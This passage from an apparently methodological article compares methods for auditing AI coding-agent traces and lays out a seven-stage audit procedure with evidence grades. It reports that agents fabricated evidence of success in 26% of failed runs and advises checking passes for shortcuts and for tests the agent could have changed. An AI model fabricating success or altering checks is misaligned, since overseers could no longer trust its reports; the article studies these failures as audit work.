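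Oderinwale compared ProcGrep with six language models on such queries, using ProcGrep's own matches as the correct answers. The score was F1, which is high only if a search returns most of the right runs and few wrong ones. ProcGrep was therefore guaranteed a perfect 1.000, while the language models scored between 0.09 and 0.28. ProcGrep took 1.1 microseconds per decision and the language models took between 0.66 and 1.73 seconds, so even the fastest model was about 600,000 times slower. The comparison shows that language models are a poor substitute for an exact search, but it doesn't show whether ProcGrep finds the runs an auditor is looking for.

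An exact search can return wrong answers if the labels are wrong. In Oderinwale's data, Claude 4 in SWE-agent never ran a test within five steps of an edit. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, which also studied Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, reports that the model consistently checked its patches with several rounds of tests. Most likely, Oderinwale's labels missed tests that Claude ran through general shell commands. If so, a ProcGrep query for untested submissions would return many runs in which the agent had tested its patch.

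*Process-Centric Analysis* turns each run into a graph called a Graphectory. Each distinct action, including its arguments, is a node that stores whether the action worked. One set of arrows gives the order of the steps, and another connects directories to the files and blocks of code inside them. If an agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to the existing node. An auditor can see whether an agent is getting closer to the fault or repeating the same steps.

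In one example, two agents fixed the same Django bug with almost identical patches. The first made five edits in a row. A label sequence would record these as five equal steps, but the last two were failed repeats. The second agent made one edit and submitted it without running anything. The graphs also distinguish edits that fail because the text to replace doesn't exist, edits that replace text with itself, and edits that undo earlier work. One agent tried and failed 183 times to replace text in the same file, until it reached its cost limit.

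The paper also searches 4,000 runs for shared strategies, meaning sequences of phases that occur in at least 30% of a group of runs. For DeepSeek-R1 in SWE-agent, the main strategy on easy tasks was to locate the fault, patch it and validate the patch, in both resolved and unresolved runs. At this level of detail, the shared strategy doesn't explain why some of those runs succeeded. The runs must differ in what the agent located or how it patched it, which an auditor can learn only from the content of the steps.

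Language models can read that content. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two kinds of agent. Scouts read a sample of the traces and propose patterns. Investigators then test each pattern on every trace. The report includes only confirmed patterns, each with a count and references to the traces.

On a test of expert-level academic questions, the system reported that in 94 of 112 wrong answers that involved Python, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agent cross-checked its result in 19 runs, but the checks tested only the calculation and not the mathematical model, so none caught the mistake. A label such as "ran code, no error" would be the same for right and wrong answers. However, a wrong mathematical model usually gives a wrong answer, so labeling a run "wrong mathematical model" partly restates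 the failure, as a "tests passed" label restates success.

Manglik and colleagues tested whether such reports are useful by giving them to professional software engineers, who had 90 minutes to improve a scaffold for spreadsheet tasks. The original scaffold solved 27.0% of the tasks. Six engineers with an Insights Generator report raised this by an average of 30.4 points, to 57.4%. Six others, with a report from a simpler system of language model agents, raised it by 16.2 points (p = 0.016 for the difference).

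All six engineers in each group received the same report, so the study compares two reports more than it compares two systems. It also had no group without a report. In a separate experiment on the same kind of tasks, a coding agent that saw neither traces nor a report raised the pass rate from about 43% to 78%, compared with 84% for one that used Insights Generator. Most of the gain with Insights Generator therefore didn't depend on the report. On a harder set of professional tasks, eight engineers with the Insights Generator report reached 20.5% and eight with the other report reached 18.4%, from a baseline of 19.4%.

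The system shares some weaknesses with the motif searches described in earlier sections. Investigators test a pattern on all the traces, including those that suggested it. The spreadsheet and academic question sets contain only one run per task, so task difficulty can explain differences between successes and failures. The system's findings are therefore best treated as candidates for a matched comparison. A report cost about $44 on average for the spreadsheet and academic sets, and $174 per round for the longer professional tasks.

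An auditor who starts reading a trace at the first error message will often start too late. In the 1,184 failed runs that *Failure as a Process* examined, the error that decided the outcome came at step 7 in the median run, while the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. Errors alone don't identify failures, since 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one. Visible error signals were about equally common in successes and failures, but agents acted on at least one of them in 92% of successes and only 37% of failures. An alphabet without a label for responding to an error would not capture this difference. However, the annotators could see how each run ended, which may have influenced what they counted as a response.

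The agent's own account is no substitute for reading. In 26% of the failures, the agent fabricated evidence of success.

### An audit in order

The following order puts the check on success first, because every later stage depends on it.

1. **Define the set of runs.** Record the task, model version, scaffold, prompt and any known teacher model for every run, and keep the failures. List any runs that crashed or that someone left out.
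2. **Check the successes.** Rerun the graders on the final results, if possible with tests the agent could not see or change. Search for known shortcuts, then read a random sample of passes from each task. Even if 59 random passes contain no shortcut, up to 5% of all passes could still contain one.
3. **Fix the alphabet.** Have two labellers who don't know the outcomes label the same steps, and report their agreement for each label. Set some tasks aside for later.
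4. **Search for shared steps.** Compare each candidate with a background model, and confirm it on the tasks set aside in stage 3.
5. **Compare successes with failures.** Match runs by task and agent, and check whether the difference holds across lineages and not just in the largest one.
6. **Read the exceptions.** Start with successes that lack a shared step and failures that contain all of them. Look for substitutes, wrong labels and grading errors, and return to stage 2 if a pass turns out to be undeserved.
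7. **Remove the step.** Block it in randomly chosen runs, compare them with runs that are otherwise the same, and check the new successes as carefully as the old ones.

The auditor can look for drift by giving both versions of the model the same tasks, scaffold and prompt, and comparing how often each shared step occurs. If the scaffold also changed, the auditor could not tell which change caused a difference in how often a step occurs.

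The auditor can then give each step one of three grades:

| Grade | Evidence required | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | The step recurs in checked successes on new tasks, more often than the background model predicts | Successful runs have this step in common |
| Shared and discriminating across lineages | The step is also more common in successes than in failures by the same agent at the same task, in several independent lineages | The step goes with success, and one family's habits don't explain it |
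| Shown to matter by removal | Blocking the step lowers the rate of checked successes in a randomised comparison | The step contributes to success under the conditions tested |

In the invented data, steps R, E, T and U could at most count as shared, because there is only one task. T also separates successes from failures, but only in two lineages, which is too few for the second grade. Nobody has tried removing any of the steps, so none qualifies for the third grade.

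A step can reach the third grade without reaching the second, as editing would in the invented data. The auditor should therefore count steps that occur in every run as candidates for removal too.
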